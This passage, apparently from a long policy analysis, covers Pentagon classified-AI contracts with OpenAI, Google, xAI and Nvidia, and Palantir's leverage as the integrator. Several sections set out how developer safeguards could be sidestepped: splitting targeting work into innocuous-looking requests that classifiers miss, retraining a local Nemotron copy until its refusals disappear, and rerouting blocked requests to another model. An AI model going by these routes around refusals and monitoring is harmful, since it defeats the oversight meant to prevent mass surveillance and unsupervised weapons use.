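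The last safeguard limits where the models run. OpenAI agreed to supply them only through the cloud, not on *edge devices*, which are computers in the field such as those aboard a drone. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an edge device. This is right for a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio, but a drone with a working connection could receive its target from a model in a distant data center. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) notes that cloud networks could run automated decision-making systems, although they are easier to control or cut off.

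OpenAI had already joined a team in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Its models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. Axios reported that OpenAI's part did not include drone control, weapon integration or target selection. OpenAI said the work complied with its usage policy.

### Whether OpenAI's approach protects more than a usage policy

OpenAI argues that its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It says other developers weakened their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. This is a fair description of Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained to refuse less often and could not monitor. If OpenAI can see how the Pentagon uses its models, it can enforce its limits in a way Anthropic could not.

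But OpenAI would enforce weaker limits. A source told Axios that the restrictions reflected existing law and Pentagon policy, and that nobody had intended to create new legal standards. Anthropic replied that the law does not yet account for how AI can greatly increase what the government learns from data it may already collect legally, such as social media posts and location records. The March language addresses part of this objection, at least for deliberate tracking of Americans.

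It may not cover surveillance the Pentagon doesn't intend. If a unit used ChatGPT to search the messages of foreign port workers, it might also collect thousands of replies from Americans. In a letter to Hegseth, US Senator Warren (2026) asked whether the Pentagon's AI contracts allowed "incidental, non-targeted surveillance" of this kind.

The limit on weapons is looser. Warren points out that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, and she asked Hegseth whether he planned to change the Pentagon's directive on them. OpenAI says a change would make no difference, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published text only partly supports this, because the sentence about testing cites the 2023 directive by date but the sentence about human control has no date. If the Pentagon dropped a requirement for human control, it could argue that the ban had narrowed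 too. OpenAI would then have to rely on a favorable reading or on parts of the contract it hasn't published.

Anthropic had a similar worry during its own negotiations. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government that the Pentagon had offered Anthropic terms with some of the company's own language on surveillance and autonomy. Anthropic thought those terms would still let the department ignore the restrictions when it considered that necessary. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes a description of OpenAI's deal as the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". If that is accurate, Anthropic's objection applies to the February contract, but not necessarily to the language added in March.

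OpenAI's safeguards could also conflict with the Pentagon's right to use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, but the contract language it published doesn't mention them. If a classifier blocked a search that the Pentagon's lawyers had approved, OpenAI could cite its discretion and the Pentagon could cite its right to all lawful uses. Nobody outside the two organizations knows which would prevail.

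The agreement also binds only the Pentagon, so it would not restrict the State Department or the Department of Homeland Security. According to Platformer, three large labor unions sued both in October 2025, alleging that the departments had used AI for mass surveillance based on people's views.

### OpenAI's models inside Maven

OpenAI's models appear to be among those that replaced Claude in Maven, but no public source shows whether OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff also cover that use.

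How much control OpenAI keeps probably depends on how Palantir gets the models. Palantir could send each request from Maven to a cloud service where OpenAI runs its safeguards, which would fit OpenAI's statement that it will not deploy its models without them. Palantir could also get the models through its partner Microsoft, which applies its own terms to OpenAI's models on Azure. In that case, OpenAI's February agreement might not cover the sale.

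Engadget noted that the Claude models in Palantir's classified systems ran on Amazon's cloud, but that in February OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. To use OpenAI's models, Palantir had to connect Maven to another cloud or wait for the models to reach Amazon's.

Even if every request from Maven passed through OpenAI's classifiers, the classifiers might reveal little. Suppose officers are using Maven to choose targets for an airstrike. It sends ChatGPT requests to extract coordinates from field reports, then to rank buildings by the number of vehicles outside, and then to summarize the top ten. Each request looks like routine office work. Whether this use stays within OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on whether an officer then examines the list or approves it without reading it. An OpenAI engineer with a security clearance who worked with Maven's staff might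 notice the difference, but a classifier that processes only the requests could not.

The ban on use by intelligence agencies would be hard to enforce in Maven for a similar reason. If analysts from an excluded agency shared the system with Army officers, someone would have to block ChatGPT for the analysts alone. Palantir or the Pentagon could do this because they manage the user accounts, but OpenAI might see only that a request came from Maven.

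### The terms for Google, xAI and other companies

Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon in late April 2026 that is reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. According to the news site The Information, the agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Reuters summarized that report in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post but could not verify it. The Next Web reports that Google confirmed signing a deal and that the Pentagon will reach the models through an API on its classified networks.

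Under the reported wording, Google's AI is not meant for, and "should not" be used for, mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" reads more like advice than the "shall not" that contracts normally use to create a duty. The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance as long as someone supervised it. Under the contract, Google also has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticized the company for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

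Google's duty to adjust its filters may matter more than the wording on surveillance. If a filter blocked the request for 50,000 profiles, the Pentagon could tell Google to change it. The Pentagon would have to persuade OpenAI to make the same change, according to OpenAI's account of its own contract. Google might be able to observe some use through its API, but without control over its filters, it could do little about what it saw.

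Google's leaders went ahead with the classified agreement in 2026 even though nearly 600 employees had signed a letter against it, Fortune (2026) reported. In 2018, by contrast, employee protests led Google to give up its work on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyze drone footage. Google did drop out of a $100 million Pentagon drone contest, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web. A developer can still decline to build a military product, even if its contract gives it no control over how the military uses its general-purpose model.

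Less is known about xAI, which accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, before OpenAI's deal. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) mentions no limits or safeguards that xAI obtained in return, and the company did not respond to questions.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on secret and top secret networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a startup that had not yet released a model. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle took part mainly as cloud providers, so their agreements don't show what terms the developers of the models they host had accepted. The Pentagon did not answer DefenseScoop's request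 for details, and it was unclear whether all eight companies already had permission to operate on those networks (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026).

The companies' terms may differ. Fine Day Radio reported that one company's agreement called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, citing a person familiar with the agreement. In July Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of every agreement and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. She wrote that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing of substance beyond the phrase about lawful use.

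Warren argues that a lawful-use standard leaves "the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, was more positive, telling DefenseScoop that the department was right to emphasize lawful use and that access to several models would help staff learn how their answers differ. She also thought staff needed training against *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, which a developer's contract cannot rule out.

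### Running Nemotron without Nvidia

Discussing the May agreements, Michael described open-source models as a new effort for the department and a way to diversify its supply. In June, Palantir introduced a product for running Nemotron in *air-gapped* systems, which have no connection to unsecured networks. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that agencies can run the models on their own computers, train them further on their own data and own the results.

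If the analyst sends the request for 50,000 profiles to Nemotron, a copy on the agency's computers handles it, and Nvidia receives nothing. If Nemotron refuses, the agency's engineers can train that copy on examples of the answers they want until it complies. Palantir's product already includes the tools for this. According to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir unveils engine for deploying NVIDIA Nemotron*, the product records how people use the model and trains the model on those records. OpenAI would want similar records to check whether its red lines are being followed, but here they stay in the customer's isolated system.

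An open-weight model still comes with a license that lets people copy and use it under certain conditions. Nvidia sets few conditions. International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026) reports that companies can download, modify and use its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model without paying or asking permission. Under its open model license, Nvidia (2026) requires anyone who passes a model on to include the license and keep the copyright notices. People who modify a model can attach their own terms to their changes. The rules on passing a model on would not affect an agency that keeps its version to itself.

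A developer could write a stricter license that prohibits domestic surveillance, for example, or the removal of a model's safeguards. Nvidia's separate license for evaluating its software bans users from bypassing technical limits. But a developer with no access to an air-gapped system would have trouble detecting a breach. It could not see requests or sudden changes in usage, or examine the agency's modified copy. It would probably have to wait for a leak, and the people who knew about the breach could face prosecution for revealing classified information.

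Even if the developer proved a breach, that might not stop the agency from using the model either. When the federal government infringes a copyright, the owner can generally sue for money but cannot get a court order to stop the infringement. The developer could refuse to release its next model on the same terms, but the agency could keep using the one it already had.

Nvidia has little reason to fight over such restrictions. It sells the chips that AI models run on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that free AI increases demand for those chips. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to their models, so they have more to lose by giving them away.

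With Nemotron, the Pentagon avoids the danger that a developer will switch off a model during an operation. The model could still have hidden behavior, a danger Michael raised about Claude, because a developer could train it in before release. Engineers can inspect the model's parameters, but they can't tell from them how it will respond in every situation. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* argues that strong open models can match the most advanced ones when customers add software suited to their work. But Nvidia was promoting its own product, and the Pentagon has kept buying models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

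### Contract terms and control of the model

The table compares the control each developer is known to have kept on classified systems. The OpenAI entries rely on the company's own description, and the Google entries rely on the reported contract.

| Model | Who runs it | Uses the contract forbids | What the developer can observe | How the developer can stop a use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov, before its removal | The Pentagon and its contractors | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Nothing directly | Trained refusals, or withholding the next version |
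| OpenAI's models | OpenAI runs the safeguards in a classified cloud | Deliberate surveillance of Americans, and autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Classifier results and whatever cleared staff may see | Trained refusals, classifiers or ending the contract |
| Google's Gemini | Available through an API; operator not public | None in clearly binding terms | Not public | Trained refusals and filters, but Google must help change its filters on request |
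| xAI's Grok | Not public | None known beyond unlawful uses | Not public | Not public |
| Nvidia's Nemotron | The agency, often with Palantir's software | None known beyond unlawful uses | Nothing | Trained refusals, which the agency can remove |

Anthropic had the strictest contract but could not check whether the Pentagon was following it. OpenAI accepted looser limits and says it can check whether they are followed. To prevent a use, a developer therefore needs both a contract that forbids it and some role in running the model. Nvidia has neither for Nemotron and apparently does not want them.

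The government's case against Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, but OpenAI says it can update its classifiers while the military is using its models. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning, that ability might be enough to make OpenAI a supply chain risk too. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more because it accepted the lawful-use standard. A senior Pentagon official told Axios that the problem with Amodei was "ideological".

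That trust could end if OpenAI used its safeguards to block something the Pentagon wanted. By then the Pentagon would have other models to use. If a classifier stopped ChatGPT from building the 50,000 profiles, the analyst could send the same records to Nemotron, and OpenAI might never learn that the work had continued.

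## Whether Palantir gains the control that model developers lose

If ChatGPT blocks an analyst's request, the analyst might be able to try Nemotron without leaving Palantir's software. Because that software makes each developer easier to replace, developers have less power to insist on their terms. Palantir might gain the power they lose, or it might just earn more money while the government decides how to use the models.

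### Why Palantir benefits from interchangeable models

Economists call two products *complements* if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, customers buy more of the other or pay more for it. In a 2002 essay, the software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky argued that companies therefore try to turn their products' complements into *commodities*, goods so alike that sellers compete mainly on price. Microsoft, for example, licensed its operating system to many computer makers. Competition among them made computers cheap, and most of those computers needed Microsoft's software.

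Palantir's platform and a language model are complements too. Suppose an agency would pay up to $10 million a year for a system that needs both, and that running the model costs its developer $1 million. If only one developer has a good enough model, it can demand a large share of the $10 million. If four developers have equally good models, they will undercut one another until the price is close to $1 million, leaving up to $9 million for Palantir. If there were instead one good model and four interchangeable platforms, the developer would get most of the money.

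Palantir has been fairly open about this strategy. Sankar argued in April 2025 that models had become commodities and that the value now lay in tools for deploying agents, according to TBPN Digest's *Palantir's Shyam Sankar on enterprise AI autonomy, defense reformation* (2025). On an earnings call in 2026 he said, "Tokens are the new coal and AIP is the train," referring to Palantir's AI Platform (Constellation Research's *Palantir*). The comparison fits the economic argument, since a railroad needs coal but can buy it from any mine. Benzinga's *Palantir Thinks AI's Competitive Moat Is Moving Beyond OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, makes a similar case for software that sits above the models and lets customers switch between them.

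The strategy works only if several models are good enough for the same job. Sankar said on the call that within a day of adding Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, Palantir had found five real tasks on which Nemotron beat the most advanced models. That result means little unless we know how many tasks Palantir tried. Karp also said that some US government customers had moved from closed models such as Anthropic's to Nvidia's open ones, but he would not name them. But the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos during the dispute suggests that at least one agency still saw a difference between models.

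Palantir was less ready to switch models in February 2026 than Sankar had implied in 2025, when he said the company ran several in parallel. On March 12, 2026, Karp told CNBC that Palantir's products "are integrated with Anthropic" and would probably work with other language models in the future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). Karp may have been thinking of classified systems, where Claude was the only model available.

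In October Sankar told Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery that Palantir had been "stuck in the middle" of the dispute. He said he did not regret working with Anthropic and that Palantir still worked with "both frontier labs". *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Palantir has since put a lot of work into letting customers swap models safely. Palantir seems not to have finished this part of its product when the Pentagon first needed it.

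### What ties a customer to Palantir

Palantir's software centers on a shared data model that the company calls an *ontology*. It describes the things an organization works with, such as trucks and depots, and links each one to records in many databases. Suppose an Army brigade has separate databases for repairs, fuel and drivers. The repair database lists a truck under its serial number, the fuel database lists the same truck under the number painted on its bumper, and the driver database lists it next to a driver's name. Setting up Palantir's software might take four steps.

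1. Engineers connect the databases and write rules that match all three records to one truck.
2. The brigade decides who may see what. A mechanic can see the truck's repairs, for example, but not its planned route.
3. A sergeant builds an application that lists trucks due for service near a depot with the right parts.
4. A language model reads the records the sergeant is allowed to see and drafts a repair order.

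Replacing the model affects only the last step. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Deemed a ‘National Security Threat’* (2026) argues that Palantir's main strength is that customers can change models "without losing institutional knowledge". However, the same knowledge is hard to take to a competitor. The Army can copy its repair records into another system, but it would have to recreate the matching rules, the permissions and the sergeant's application.

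New York's police department ran into this problem in 2017, when it was replacing Palantir's software with a system it had built with IBM. BuzzFeed News reported that the department wanted the analysis its officers had produced in the old software, but that Palantir supplied it in a format the new system could not use. The two sides disagreed about what Palantir owed the department.

Tools for choosing between models can increase this dependence. Sankar wants each customer to build its own benchmark, a set of tests based on its real work, and use it to compare and improve models. This is good advice, since testing is much of the work of replacing a model. But if the tests and the models trained on them exist only in Palantir's software, each new benchmark helps the customer leave OpenAI but also makes Palantir harder to replace.

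Contracts also tie the Pentagon to Palantir. By March 23, less than four weeks after the order to remove Claude, the Pentagon had reportedly decided to make Maven a *program of record*, which normally gives a system a lasting place in the department's budget. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026), citing Reuters, says the status makes it easier for the rest of the military to adopt Maven.

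Divergent Compute's *Swappable*, an analysis written partly for investors, lists several other deals. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the spending limit on Maven by $795 million, to $1.3 billion through 2029. That August the Army signed an enterprise agreement, a single Army-wide contract for software and data services, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement worth up to $1 billion in February 2026. These figures are ceilings, so the agencies may spend much less. But an Army unit that needs new software can order Palantir's through an existing agreement, while a competitor may first have to win a contract.

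Developers may depend on Palantir as well. Briefly's *Trump is booting Anthropic from the military. Palantir helped bring it there* notes that Palantir and its partners have approval to host very sensitive military data, and predicts that Claude's competitors will probably need to connect to Palantir's technology. This was a reasonable forecast for Maven, but it is less convincing for the Pentagon as a whole because OpenAI and Google have since signed their own classified agreements.

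### What it would cost to replace Palantir

There appears to be no public estimate of what it would cost to replace Palantir in a system like Maven, but an invented example can show which parts matter most. Suppose the agency with 200 workflows, which needed 3,100 hours to replace a model on an existing platform, also has 50 databases. Connecting and matching each database on a new platform would take 200 hours, and rebuilding each workflow would take 60 hours instead of the 15 needed to test and repair it after a model change.

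| Work | Replacing the model | Replacing Palantir |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, permissions and security approval | 100 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Connecting and matching 50 databases | None | 10,000 hours |
| Repairing or rebuilding 200 workflows | 3,000 hours | 12,000 hours |
| Total | 3,100 hours | 24,000 hours |

On these assumptions, replacing Palantir takes nearly eight times as much work as replacing the model. The agency would also have to run two platforms side by side for months and retrain every user.

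Coding agents could shrink the difference. If they reduced the work to 50 hours per database and 20 per workflow, replacing Palantir would take 8,500 hours, less than three times as much as replacing the model. Karp has complained that model companies don't bother to solve customers' problems today because they expect better models to make those problems disappear, the Miami Herald reported. If the companies are even partly right, Palantir's software could become the cheap complement to their models.

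### Palantir's demands on Anthropic

A company that controls access to customers can set terms for its suppliers. In September 2026, The Information reported that Palantir, Nvidia and the government consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton were demanding new guarantees from AI developers or reducing their use of the developers' models. The three companies feared that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their confidential information. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable had added to this worry.

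Palantir wanted *zero data retention*, which means that the developer does not store prompts or answers after the model responds. It also wanted Anthropic to make the promise irrevocable, so that a later policy change could not undo it.

News outlets disagree on whether Palantir got the guarantee from Anthropic. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) says that Palantir "pressed" Anthropic for the guarantee before it would offer Anthropic's models through its software. TMTPost's *英伟达、Palantir等据报限制使用OpenAI和Anthropic最先进AI模型*, a brief item on a Chinese business site, says that Anthropic had already agreed to it for all its models. The original story, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*, names Palantir in its headline among the companies restricting their use of the models. Its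 summary covers both companies that made demands and companies that used the models less, so Palantir may only have made demands.

These accounts all come from The Information, whose report the other two outlets summarized. According to Reuters, the claim about Palantir came from one person familiar with the discussions, and neither company immediately responded to questions. It is plausible that the demand was made, since it fits what Karp has said in public. He told The Information in July that businesses feared developers would use what they learned from customers to "compete against me". Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on customers' data unless a company opts in.

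If Anthropic did agree, it gave up the ability to review past requests for signs of misuse, while Palantir and its customers could still keep records of those requests. That would shift some control from a developer to an integrator, though mostly in commercial and civilian work, since Anthropic already could not see into the Pentagon's classified systems.

Palantir made the demand to protect its customers' information from a supplier, which those customers presumably wanted. The demand did not concern what a government could use Claude for. A company has a much harder time imposing a limit that its customer does not want.

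### Whether Palantir limits what governments do

A customer that can't easily leave may have to accept terms it dislikes. If an hour of work costs $100, replacing Palantir would cost the invented agency $2.4 million, compared with $310,000 for replacing the model. If Palantir forbade a use worth $1 million to the agency, leaving would cost more than the use is worth, so the agency would probably accept the restriction. If a model developer forbade the same use, the agency would replace the model, provided that another was just as good. Palantir therefore has more power than a model developer to insist on a restriction, if it wants one.

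Karp told Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, that he supported giving the Pentagon "wide license" to use AI because China, Russia and Iran would build the same tools. He said he would favor very heavy legal constraints if he knew those countries wouldn't.

Karp takes a different view of agencies that work inside the United States. He said he was "totally in favor" of limits on how they use AI, and that technology companies should form a consortium to decide what they would and would not do. The interview includes no specific limit he would support. He was also confident that Anthropic's fears about the Pentagon were misplaced, since there was "never a sense" that it would use these products domestically. His assurance was about the Pentagon's plans, but Anthropic wanted a rule that would still apply if those plans changed.

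Palantir has built some of its views into its products and organization. Its Privacy and Civil Liberties team, which includes engineers, lawyers and philosophers, works on features that protect privacy, and employees can report concerns to an ethics hotline. The privacy features help a customer restrict what its own staff can see, for example by hiding a truck's route from a mechanic. They offer less protection if the customer's leaders want surveillance, because the customer usually decides who gets access.

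Palantir's clearest refusal concerned immigration enforcement. The company told Amnesty International in 2020 that it had declined contracts with US Customs and Border Protection and with the deportation branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) because of human rights concerns. Declining a customer is easier than restricting one that already depends on the software. The refusal ended in 2025, when Palantir accepted a $30 million ICE contract for a system to help select people for deportation and track their departures.

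There seems to be no well-documented case of Palantir blocking a lawful use by a US agency that already had its software. Such disputes could easily stay private, but Palantir would have had good reason to publicize a refusal, because civil liberties groups have long accused it of enabling surveillance and some of its own employees have criticized its work for ICE.

Palantir also leaves the choice of models largely to its customers. Sankar told Thompson that the company itself doesn't use models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek but lets commercial customers choose their own. The best-known limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude came from Anthropic, and Palantir accepted them to offer the model. When a Palantir executive came to suspect that Anthropic disapproved of the Venezuela raid, he or she reportedly told the Pentagon.

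Microsoft has shown that a platform owner can refuse a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft opened a review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He cited Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it had examined its own business records without reading the customer's data. But it learned about the use from journalists, and the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the ministry, and Israel is a much smaller customer than the Pentagon.

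Palantir probably could have done something similar in its commercial or foreign business. It would be harder on the Pentagon's classified networks, because the government controls access to the systems and the clearances of the people who run them. Palantir would also have to want to do it, and Karp told CNBC in June that Maven makes language models "actually lethal and useful on the battlefield", according to *Alex Karp* (2026).

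### What happened to Palantir after the ban on Claude

Analysts who think power is moving to Palantir can point to the government's continued purchases from the company after Trump banned Claude. Divergent Compute argues that Washington "banned the component and kept the platform". Federal agencies committed $541 million to Palantir contracts in fiscal year 2024, $1.02 billion in 2025, and $1.04 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. The 2026 total includes a record $629.7 million in the quarter of the ban. In July the investment firm D.A. Davidson raised its rating of Palantir, arguing that a company of this kind would face only a "minor transition" when it changed models.

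Divergent Compute draws cautious conclusions from this. The record quarter was 201% above the same quarter a year earlier, but the quarter before the ban was already up 255%, so the ban did not start the growth and may have had no effect on it. The analysis also found no evidence that Palantir had lobbied for restrictions on AI developers, and acknowledged that removing Claude from Maven cost the company something. It says documented damage to Maven from the removal would disprove its argument. No such damage has come to light, though the people who would know best have had reasons to stay quiet.

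Some investors doubt that Palantir's advantage will last. In November 2025 the fund Scion Asset Management disclosed put options on about $912 million of Palantir stock, which would gain value if the shares fell. Divergent Compute describes the disagreement as being about whether Palantir's political standing gives it lasting protection. A government that can drop a favored model in an afternoon might one day turn against Palantir's platform as well.

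These spending figures are good evidence that agencies depend on Palantir, but they don't establish that Palantir decides how agencies use AI. The ban itself is the best argument that the government is still in charge. The Pentagon ordered Palantir to remove a component from Palantir's own product, and Palantir did so even though the component worked well and some users wanted to keep it. Administration officials had told Axios in February that it was unworkable for the military to argue with Anthropic over individual uses, and they would surely object to arguing with Palantir for the same reason.

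The government can also punish Palantir in ways a private customer could not. The law it used against Anthropic covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, so it could apply to Palantir, which regularly updates software the military relies on. Palantir also has more to lose, since it earned $687 million from the US government in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times the maximum value of Anthropic's two-year Pentagon deal.

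But Palantir's obedience in the Claude case is weak evidence of what would happen in a real conflict with the Pentagon, because Karp largely agreed with the Pentagon about how freely it should be able to use AI. The Pentagon would also find it much harder to carry out a threat to exclude Palantir. It would lose Maven itself, shortly after making it a program of record, whereas excluding Anthropic removed only one component of Maven, which three other developers were ready to replace. Commanders would have to keep using Palantir's software after a ban for far longer than they kept using Claude.

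A disagreement is more likely at an agency such as the Department of Homeland Security, where Karp says he favors limits and where Palantir now has an agreement worth up to $1 billion. If the department wanted to use Palantir's software to track the movements of people who attend protests, and its lawyers approved, Palantir could refuse, and the department would struggle to replace it quickly. But refusing could put a large contract and Palantir's good relations with the administration at risk, and Karp has not said publicly whether he would refuse.
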